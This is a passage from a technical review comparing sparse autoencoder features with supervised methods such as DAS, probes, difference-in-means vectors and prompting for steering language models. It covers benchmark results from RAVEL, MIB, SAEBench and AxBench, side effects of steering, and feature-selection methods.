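τ = share of pairs that both scores rank the same way − share that they rank in opposite ways

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance (τ) was 0.298, meaning the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token, and disappeared at 520. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't measure how well a single feature's label predicts what that feature does.

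The choice of features made a bigger difference. The researchers tried selecting features by Arad and colleagues' output score and by a measure of their own, which is how much amplifying a feature changes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The table shows the average steering scores.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
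| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These results are the main evidence for a common defence of SAEs, that their dictionaries contain useful features but people have been choosing the wrong ones. Selecting features by output score raised the steering score by at least 70% in every model. But the highest possible score is 2, so even the selected features steered poorly on average. The gains in the last row are probably overstated, because they come from the group of features that steered best out of several tried for each SAE.

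After selection, interpretability had almost no correlation with the percentage by which an SAE's steering score improved (τ = −0.07). This doesn't establish the study's conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretability could still be linked to the final score.

### Correlation with a behaviour is not control over it

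Many developers run a set of prompts, record some behaviour, and look for features whose activations rise and fall with it, rather than starting from labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that such evidence generally can't determine what changing a feature will do. Steering can create combinations of activations that never occur in natural prompts, so those prompts don't show how the model will respond to them.

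Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are equal on every prompt, and later layers use only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output. Data from ordinary prompts would not show which number the later layers use, however much we collected.

To see how much this matters in practice, Guo and colleagues compared two estimates of a feature's effect. The first, β, is the slope of a straight line that predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the activation's dot product with the feature's decoder direction. The second, α, uses the model's gradients:

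α = average over prompts of ∇F(h)·d

Here F is the log-probability of the correct answer and d is the decoder direction, scaled to length one. This is the earlier approximation for small pushes, averaged over prompts. The tests covered four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. α was typically 3% to 5% as large as β. Steering the models by a small amount gave results that matched α almost exactly, so the correlations had overstated the effect more than twentyfold.

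The correlations could also get the direction wrong. For steering, α and β had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of feature-task combinations, although sampling noise may explain some of these. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero. When the output changed, gradients predicted the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the straight-line fit.

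That last range makes correlation look worse than it is, because a prediction of no change counts as a miss. The straight-line fit used only the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the fit predicted little or no change for about a third of the features even though gradients showed an effect, and almost none of those features fired on the last token.

In one example, a correlational method ranked features badly. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

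Gradients can help choose better features, and they need only one backward pass per prompt, the same computation used in training. In 28 tests, each covering one model and one task, Guo and colleagues steered every candidate feature at a strength based on its highest observed activation. Ranking by α put the most effective feature first in 16 tests, compared with 3 for the correlational method that had supplied the candidates and 1 for β.

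This result also supports the view that feature selection is much of the problem. However, α became unreliable for most features at five times that strength, and Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects usually require setting features to values beyond their observed range. The tests measured only the probability of the correct answer, so a feature with a large α could still have large side effects.

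### Features that match a concept but never fire

Another way to check a dictionary is to compare its decoder directions with a direction already known to represent a concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this check on a small artificial network, where the true directions are known. The network compressed 32 concepts into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on its activations, and counted a concept as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's true direction. Bal then presented each concept alone and checked whether the matching feature fired.

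The good SAE recovered all 22 concepts, but two of the matching features never fired. The poor SAE recovered 18, and three of its matches never fired. The 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the poor SAE's 22 closest matches never fired. The text identifies only one of those 17 as having reached the 0.90 threshold for recovery, so 77% isn't the failure rate among recovered concepts.

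The two silent matches in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. They were silent because the network had stored some concepts in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. Suppose "hot" has direction (1, 0), "cold" has direction (−1, 0), and the SAE has one feature for both, with decoder direction (1, 0). A hot activation of (3, 0) gives a dot product of 3, so the feature fires. A cold activation of (−3, 0) gives −3, which the encoder turns into zero, so the feature doesn't fire.

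A developer can't suppress "cold" by setting this feature to zero, because the feature is already zero whenever "cold" is present. But subtracting its decoder direction still produces "cold". In the good SAE, Bal found that subtracting the decoder directions of the two silent features moved the target concept 203 and 310 times as much as the average other concept, while setting the features to zero had no effect. Better training wouldn't fix this problem, and unlike absorption, it can occur when neither concept implies the other.

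There is little evidence from real models. Bal ran a similar audit on an SAE for GPT-2-small with 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even after Bal lowered the matching threshold to 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. Setting a matched feature to zero typically changed the scores of that concept's words about 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' words. A ratio this low would mean poor isolation, but with only seven concepts the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 5.3.

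The same decoder direction was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This may be because the dictionary has too few separate directions, or because the estimated concept directions all contain something unrelated to the concepts.

### The same feature at different strengths

Researchers often confirm a label by steering with the feature at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried a range of positive and negative strengths. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fired most on disclaimers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They steered with it while the model answered each of eight questions about its own nature 12 times.

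| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should have produced at least as many disclaimers. At +500, the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher, but most of its answers broke down into repeated phrases. Only 12 of the 96 answers had varied vocabulary and no repeated run of five words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The feature may have a second effect that its label misses, but the damage to the text makes this hard to judge.

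A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gives clearer evidence. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% on three open-ended questions, as its label would predict. But the model also called itself "we" in every answer, up from 5.6% without steering, which the label would not predict. The text was almost as varied as normal.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such cases are. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no other clear example, but the strengths that changed Qwen's style also damaged its text, so the screen could easily have missed some.

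Their work also casts doubt on a common test for damaged text, which checks for very short answers and words repeated many times in a row. The test flagged none of the Qwen answers at +500, although their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Other studies that use only this kind of test may have wrongly counted repetitive text as successful steering.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

Side effects on behaviour were already apparent in 2024. Duan cites work by O'Brien and colleagues, who found that steering a model towards refusing harmful requests improved its safety but worsened unrelated abilities. Anthropic published a study of features related to social bias in the same year. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, it found that the model's abilities declined when the steering strength was outside a moderate range. They report that it also found off-target effects, and that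 steering a feature did not always have the effect suggested by what activated it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined the damage from changing several features together. They subtracted three directions from Qwen's activations, one each for AI disclaimers, philosophy of mind, and wonder about the cosmos. Three of the six prompts, including a request for a tomato soup recipe, had nothing to do with these subjects. At a strength of −500, 7 of 72 outputs contained meaningless codes in place of words or quantities. The recipe, for example, kept its layout but listed "Vc. 100+" of tomato.

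Subtracting any one of the three directions at that strength left the unrelated tasks intact. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the three together make a push almost twice as large. When the researchers pushed the philosophy feature alone about as hard as that, 1 of 90 outputs contained the codes. The difference from 7 of 72 is suggestive, but the confidence intervals overlap.

To test whether any three features would have had the same effect, the researchers built five other triples from features that were active during ordinary tasks. They matched these triples to the original for the size of the combined push and for how little the directions overlapped. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes.

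However, the other triples failed the standard test for damaged text more often, on between 8.3% and 54.2% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the original triple. The search for codes also used patterns seen in the original triple's output, so it would miss other kinds of damage. The comparison shows that the kind of damage depends on which features a developer changes, not that the original triple does more damage overall.

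It also doesn't show what happens when a developer sets features to zero, which acts only on tokens where those features are active. A fixed push of −500 acts on every token and can take a feature's component far below zero.

Random directions caused less damage than feature directions in all three models that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they applied negative pushes of similar size along both kinds of direction on the unrelated tasks. The standard test flagged 12.5% of outputs with one feature and 20.8% with three, but none with random directions. This suggests that the dictionary contains directions the model uses, so large changes along them are also more dangerous.

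### Consistency and isolation in 1,200 features

Duan tested far more features, 300 in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but steered much more weakly. Duan added each feature's decoder direction with a strength of 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it weakly or not at all, and some were random.

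The results use Duan's two measures described earlier, stability across passages and collateral. Collateral is the number of later SAE features that change by more than 0.05 relative to the size of the effect on next-token scores.

Duan tested whether these results could be predicted without steering. The predictors included how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of its neighbours (its crowding), which other features tend to fire with it, and how strongly its direction would affect next-token scores if later layers were skipped. Duan fitted a linear model to four fifths of the features and used it to predict results for the rest. When the model left out how strongly each feature fires, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features disturbed.

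In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of how many features were disturbed, but in Pythia and Llama the direct effect on next-token scores was a better predictor. A developer would therefore have to refit the predictions for each model and dictionary, which means steering a few hundred features first.

In a second experiment, Duan used the predictions to pick 25 to 32 features expected to steer cleanly and an equal number expected not to, none of them used in the fitting. Steering them on new passages gave these averages. The first two columns of numbers show absolute stability.

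| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions clearly improved stability in the two smaller models and reduced collateral in Llama. They also reduced collateral in GPT-2 and Gemma, but the evidence is weaker for GPT-2 and the reduction is tiny in Gemma. The collateral figures aren't comparable between models because each model has its own SAE at the later layer.

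Stability was only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 in the smaller models. Adding the same direction in Gemma or Llama changed next-token scores quite differently from one passage to the next. Gemma's signed stability was even lower, at 0.08 to 0.10, so on some passages the change was in the opposite direction to the average change. In GPT-2 and Pythia, signed and absolute stability were equal to three decimal places, so such reversals were rare or absent.

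Duan tested no steering vectors or random directions, so the result does not show that SAE features are less consistent than steering vectors. The smaller models had ReLU SAEs, while Gemma had a JumpReLU SAE and Llama a TopK one, so the lower consistency in the larger models could come from the type of SAE rather than from model size. The averages come from the small groups in the second experiment, not from all 300 features.

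A strength of 1 is also tiny for Gemma. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths of up to 400 in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where the average activation at their layer had a length of about 772. Duan's results may not hold at strengths large enough to change what a model writes.

A feature can have low stability even if its label is accurate. A feature that makes text more formal might promote "therefore" in one passage and "residence" in another. The next-token scores would change in different ways, but a reader would see the same effect both times. High stability can also mislead, because the measure uses raw scores. Adding the same amount to every token's score on every passage would look like a consistent effect, even though it wouldn't change any probabilities.

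Collateral has a similar weakness, because it depends on the steering strength even after Duan divides by the size of the effect. If a push changes three later features by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, only one passes the threshold of 0.05. Doubling the push doubles the effect on the output but triples the number of features that pass, so collateral rises by half. In GPT-2, raising the strength from 0.5 to 1 more than doubled collateral for the features that Duan predicted to be clean.

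### How much can better selection fix?

Duan's second experiment directly tests whether developers should choose their features more carefully. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral than those predicted to be messy, and the two groups had equally large effects on the output. But this compares the two extremes of the predictions. In GPT-2, the same comparison showed a 13% reduction, but the reduction was only 9% relative to randomly chosen features, and that 9% could be due to chance.

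A larger dictionary didn't solve the problem either. When Duan replaced Llama's 32,000-feature SAEs with 128,000-feature ones, stability was still only 0.21 to 0.26. The difference in collateral between the predicted groups was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Duan could pick the cleanest features in the sample regardless of what they represented, but a developer who wants to control the concept of baseball has to choose among features related to baseball. Better labels, such as those Jørgensen and Hansen derived from Stack Exchange tags, may help the developer find a more suitable feature. But a better label doesn't change the feature's decoder direction, so any side effects of steering along that direction will remain.

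## Which method better changes one variable and leaves the rest alone?

A developer who has labelled examples of a variable, such as the country a city is in, can use them to learn a direction for it instead of looking for a matching SAE feature. Several benchmarks compare the two approaches on tasks where researchers know what a perfect intervention would do. Directions learned from labels do better in most of these comparisons. SAEs have come close on one narrow task, though, and have an advantage when the aim is to suppress something only where it occurs.

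### Transplanting a city's country

Most of the comparisons use interchange interventions, which copy part of an activation from one prompt into another. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to test how well different methods separate facts about the same thing. The experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". The experimenter then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of" and, at the last token of "Paris", replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the country with the same part from Tokyo. If the model answers "Japan", the replacement changed the country. The experimenter then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

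Suppose activations have two numbers, the country lies along u = (0.6, 0.8), and the language lies along the perpendicular direction w = (−0.8, 0.6). The activation for Paris is (5, 0), which has 3 units of u and −4 of w. The activation for Tokyo is (2, 6), which has 6 units of u and 2 of w. Giving Paris the country of Tokyo means adding 3 units of u:

(5, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.8, 2.4)

The result has 6 units of u, like Tokyo, and still −4 units of w, like Paris. A method that treated the second number as the country would produce (5, 6). That activation has 7.8 units of u and −0.4 of w, so its country value overshoots Tokyo's and its language value moves more than halfway from Paris's to Tokyo's.

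When the variable occupies several perpendicular directions u₁ to uₖ, all of length one, the formula is:

h′ = h + Σⱼ ((h_source − h)·uⱼ) uⱼ

This is the same operation as clamping, except that the value comes from the second prompt. With an SAE, the experimenter encodes the activations from both prompts, copies the chosen features' values from the second to the first, and decodes the result. Copied values always stay within the range that real prompts produce, whereas Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond that range to get interesting effects. A method that scores well on these tests can separate two variables, but it may not do so under strong steering.

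RAVEL covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. It scores a method as follows:

cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the transplanted value

isolation = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

On RAVEL, an intervention that did nothing would score 0% for cause and 100% for isolation, for a disentanglement score of 50%. RAVEL scores are therefore less impressive than they look, and a score near 50% is no better than leaving the model alone. The harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use would give the same intervention zero.

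### Learning directions from the results of interventions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the supervised method that these benchmarks use for comparison. DAS starts with k random perpendicular directions. It performs the transplant along them, checks how much probability the model gives to the answer that should result, and uses gradient descent to adjust the directions. The model's own weights stay frozen. For the Paris example, the loss is:

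Loss = −log P("Japan" after the transplant)

Nothing in this loss concerns the language, so DAS can do well with directions that change both attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term, which makes the model keep its original answers to questions about the other attributes:

Loss = −log P("Japan" after the transplant) − average of log P(original answer after the transplant)

This version is called multi-task DAS. An ordinary steering vector, computed as a difference in means, depends only on activations, while both versions of DAS learn from what the model does after each intervention and can use many directions at once. Multi-task DAS did well on RAVEL with about 4% of the available dimensions, or roughly 160 directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

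The table gives disentanglement scores for Llama-2-7B, in percent, at the best layer for each method. One column shows results for entities absent from the training data, and the other for new prompt wordings.

| Method | What it learned from | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | Unlabelled text, then attribute labels to choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
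| Linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected coordinates | Results of interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Results of interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Results of interventions, including isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored slightly lower than doing nothing would have. It was weak by later standards, with 16,384 features and a training set of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. The experimenters also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so anything the SAE failed to reconstruct was lost.

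The linear probe's result matters more for representation control because the probe, like a difference in means, used labels but wasn't trained on the results of interventions. It did hardly better than the SAE, so most of DAS's advantage seems to come from training on interventions rather than from using labels. RAVEL didn't include a difference in means, so it doesn't show that an ordinary steering vector would beat an SAE.

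Country and language were also among the hardest pairs to separate. Even multi-task DAS couldn't change one without affecting the other, though it could separate language from continent. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the model itself ties a city's language to its country. If so, no choice of direction would give a perfect score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

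In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with much better SAEs, taken from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. They chose features with a trained mask, which gives each feature a number that determines how much of its value to copy from the other prompt. Training adjusts these numbers according to the results of interventions, until each feature is either selected or left out. They also applied the same kind of mask to the ordinary coordinates of the activation, which need no dictionary.

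The table shows the percentage of prompts the model answered correctly after a transplant, averaged over layers. Half of the prompts were about the transplanted attribute, so doing nothing would again score about 50%.

| Model and attribute | DAS | Ordinary coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 57 | 53 | 49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 62 | 54 | 53 |
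| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 63 | 58 | 55 |

The averages include layers where the model may not yet have retrieved the fact. At the best layer of Gemma, SAE features reached 72, 56 and 59, still well below 85, 67 and 70 for DAS.

Multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that the model first works out the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. To test this, they transplanted the position from one question into a second question that used different letters. If the transplanted position is the third, the model should give the letter of the second question's third option. In Gemma, this worked 77% of the time with DAS, 63% with ordinary coordinates and 51% with SAE features. The training set had only 110 questions, so DAS didn't need much labelled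 data to outperform the other two.

Every method did badly on two-digit addition. The target was a variable that records whether to carry a one. Replacing its value during 17 + 25 with the "don't carry" value from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. DAS, coordinates and SAE features all scored between 31% and 33% in Gemma. The model may have no such variable, in which case the low scores reflect a wrong hypothesis rather than a failure of the methods.

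Later work has widened the gap. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear steps. The simpler one scored 84, 70 and 72 on continent, country and language in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for ordinary DAS. But a sufficiently flexible nonlinear function can compute a variable that the model doesn't represent, so some of the improvement may come from the method building the variable. The organisers call for more controls to check this.

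### What the labels make unfair

DAS learns its directions from the same kind of intervention that the benchmark tests. An SAE learns its directions without country labels, so it would be surprising if it outperformed DAS. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a target for unsupervised methods. The result is still useful in practice, because a developer who cares about one known variable and has labels for it should use them to learn the direction. It doesn't measure how useful an SAE is to a developer who has no labels or doesn't yet know which variable matters.

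The comparison between SAE features and ordinary coordinates is much fairer. Neither set of directions was created using labels, and the same kind of mask then selected from both. If sparse training had separated the model's variables, the SAE should have done clearly better, but it was slightly worse on all six city tests. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, had already found a similar result with four other SAEs when they tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and vice versa. The SAEs struggled to match ordinary coordinates, and none came close to DAS.

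This is the strongest evidence against the claim that SAE features are more precise. One important limit is that the mask requires labels for both methods. In practice, a developer can often find an SAE feature by reading its description, while a single coordinate rarely has a useful one. The benchmark scores don't reflect this advantage.

### SAEBench and the results of 2026

*SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with each other. Its version of RAVEL covers cities and Nobel laureates, and it trains the mask on 7,000 examples to improve cause and isolation together. The supervised target, multi-task DAS combined with a mask, scored 0.87. It had more parameters to train and got ten passes through the data instead of two, so the comparison favors it.

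Chanin measured a disentanglement score of 0.706 for a standard Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Doing nothing scores 0.5, and the SAE covers a little over half of the distance from there to the supervised target. An SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs, so there is little sign of progress since Gemma Scope.

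Repairing known faults in SAEs hasn't reliably helped either. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together by training nested dictionaries of different sizes, did best on RAVEL in SAEBench's original comparison. But *C²R* (2026) introduced a training penalty that reduced both feature splitting and absorption without much change in RAVEL scores. This may be because the mask can select all the pieces of a split feature at once, so splitting does less harm in this test than it would when a developer turns up a single feature.

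The mask also makes it hard to tell what the SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. An SAE with entirely random decoder directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. When the directions could move a little from their random starting points, the score reached 0.78, higher than for normal SAEs. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a mask trained on labels can select a useful combination of directions even if they mean nothing individually.

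This experiment is weaker evidence against SAEs than the 0.78 suggests. The restricted directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each could still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to its starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The SAE with fully random directions is the cleaner control, and the normally trained SAE clearly outperformed it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

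SAEBench has two other measures of intervention, which work on probes instead of the model's answers. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The experimenter sets the features most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data:

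score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and an unbiased classifier gets 0.95, the score is 0.5. The other measure, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features for one class, such as dentists. It then subtracts the average accuracy loss on other classes from the loss on dentists. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

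These measures are close to what a developer would want to know, but Chanin found that neither is reliable. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAE trained for longer, as though an untrained SAE were better. On artificial data, the spurious-correlation score was also negatively correlated with true quality when many features were removed. RAVEL gave nearly the same disentanglement score each time Chanin repeated it on one SAE. However, it requires a real language model, whose true features nobody knows, so Chanin couldn't check whether a higher score means a better SAE.

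### A task where SAEs nearly matched supervision

The best result for SAEs on a task with known answers comes from indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small can do this, and researchers have worked out in detail which of its parts do the task.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used labels to build an ideal dictionary for the task. The dictionary has one feature for each value of three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order of the names. About three active features are enough to approximate an activation. To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, an experimenter replaces the "Mary" feature with the "Anna" feature and leaves the other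 two alone. This dictionary is a fairer target for an SAE than DAS is because, like an SAE, it has to describe each activation as a sum of a few features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) then compared several kinds of SAE with the supervised features. Using a simple, low-compute rule to choose which SAEs to edit with greatly improved on earlier results. TopK SAEs chosen this way almost matched the supervised features in edit quality. Poor results elsewhere could therefore partly reflect a poor choice of SAE.

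It's hard to say how far this generalises. Chaudhary and Geiger studied the same small model and got poor results, so the task, the way of choosing SAEs, or both must matter. Names in a fixed sentence pattern are probably easy for an SAE, since each name is a distinct item that is either present or absent. A city's country and language are properties the model has to look up, and they nearly always go together. *MIB* includes indirect object identification, but its published baselines for that task don't include SAEs, so it doesn't test Makelov's result.

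### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

A more practical success came from a company that was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by running it on many generated inputs. The company didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), but the model kept writing them. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried and given up on better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers.

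In 2024, Karvonen, Pai, Wang and Keigwin used SAE features to detect regular expressions and steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from them. They trained the SAEs, which are in Tilde Research's *sieve coding* collection, on activations from three of the model's layers, using Python code and instructions for writing it. For comparison, they trained supervised probes on data they had assembled and steered with the resulting directions. The SAE features prevented regular expressions more effectively and had fewer side effects.

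Both methods had labels here, but good labels were scarce, which is the situation where an unsupervised dictionary should be most useful. A better dataset might have produced a better probe. Regular expressions are also easy to detect in finished code, so a program could reject any line that contains one and have the model try again. The company hadn't put the method into production when the team published the case. The case remains a single example, though it came from a real user's problem rather than a benchmark.

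### Why suppression suits a sparse encoder

Regular expressions are a good target for an SAE because they are rare. Suppose a feature for them fires on one token in 1,000, and suppressing it moves the activation by 50. Clamping the feature directly changes only that one token, although attention can carry the effect to later tokens. Adding a fixed vector of the same size directly changes all 1,000. The average direct disturbance per token is 0.05 for clamping and 50 for the fixed vector, even if both use the same direction.

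The encoder also lets the developer estimate side effects before intervening. SAEBench's unlearning test, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, first discards any feature whose firing rate on ordinary Wikipedia text exceeds a limit of 0.1% or 1%. From the rest, it takes the 10 or 20 features that fire most often on biology text and clamps them to negative values whenever they become active. An SAE's score is the lowest accuracy on biology questions that it can achieve while the model still answers more than 99% of unrelated questions correctly. The test counts only questions that the model originally got right.

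How well this approach works depends on the layer. Gemma Scope SAEs at the latest layers tested, such as layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, scored close to zero regardless of width.

A supervised detector can control a steering vector in the same way, as in the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues, so this kind of selectivity isn't unique to SAEs. But an SAE provides a ready-made detector for every feature in its dictionary, without a labelled dataset for each one. RAVEL can't measure that benefit because it intervenes only at the last token of the entity's name, so it doesn't test whether a detector stays off elsewhere.

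## Which steers open-ended text better?

Free text has no answer key, unlike a test of whether a transplanted country changes the model's answer to "Japan". A model steered towards baseball while it explains how to work out a tip may mention baseball too often, too rarely, or in a way that ruins the explanation, so someone has to judge the result. Many comparisons on free text use AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, or borrow its scoring. In their tests, prompting for the concept worked better than any steering method, and SAE features did worse than a difference in means. Later researchers have found SAE features that steer much better, though still not as well as a prompt.

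### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench tests two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each layer has its own list of 500 concepts, taken from labels that a language model wrote for SAE features. Some of the labels are awkward, such as "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". Methods that need training data get 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

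In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions. Another language model, the judge, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or 0 if any rating is 0:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same scoring. They steered Gemma-2-9B with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. Its score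 was 0 because one rating was 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

The ratings are whole numbers, so an answer rated above 0 on all three gets an overall score of at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of answers did all three things even minimally.

### The AxBench results

The table gives averages over both models and both layers. The detection scores come from a separate test of how well each method recognises passages that contain the concept. Each score is the probability that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

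| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature that supplied the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. LoRA trains a small adapter on the example answers, while LoReFT trains an edit to a few dimensions of the prompt's activations. Wu and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights only on the smaller model, where it scored 0.676.

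For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. This is the right baseline for anyone deciding whether to steer at all, because a developer can also make use of Gemma's training to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen say that training can make the comparison seem unfair. Prompting's lead was much larger in the bigger model. In Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.70 on one layer's concepts and 0.73 on the other's, almost the same as LoReFT. In Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77.

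The detection test is fairly easy, since a classifier that looks only at which words a passage contains reaches 0.914. SAE features scored only 0.695 when the experimenters chose them by their labels. Choosing the feature that best separated the training examples raised detection to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes had excellent detection but the worst steering in the table, a pattern similar to that of Zou and colleagues' classifier direction for high-utility scenarios.

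The concept list favours the SAE in one respect, because every concept came from the label of a feature in the dictionary and the test therefore included no concept that the dictionary lacked. Difference in means was handicapped by an unmatched contrast set. The answers with the concept and the answers without it responded to different instructions, so the vectors may have picked up differences between the instructions. The gap between 0.239 and 0.165 is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare when a developer uses each of them well.

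Using the same examples, ReFT-r1 did more than twice as well as a difference in means, probably because, like DAS, it learns from the model's behavior during an intervention.

### Steering with better SAE features

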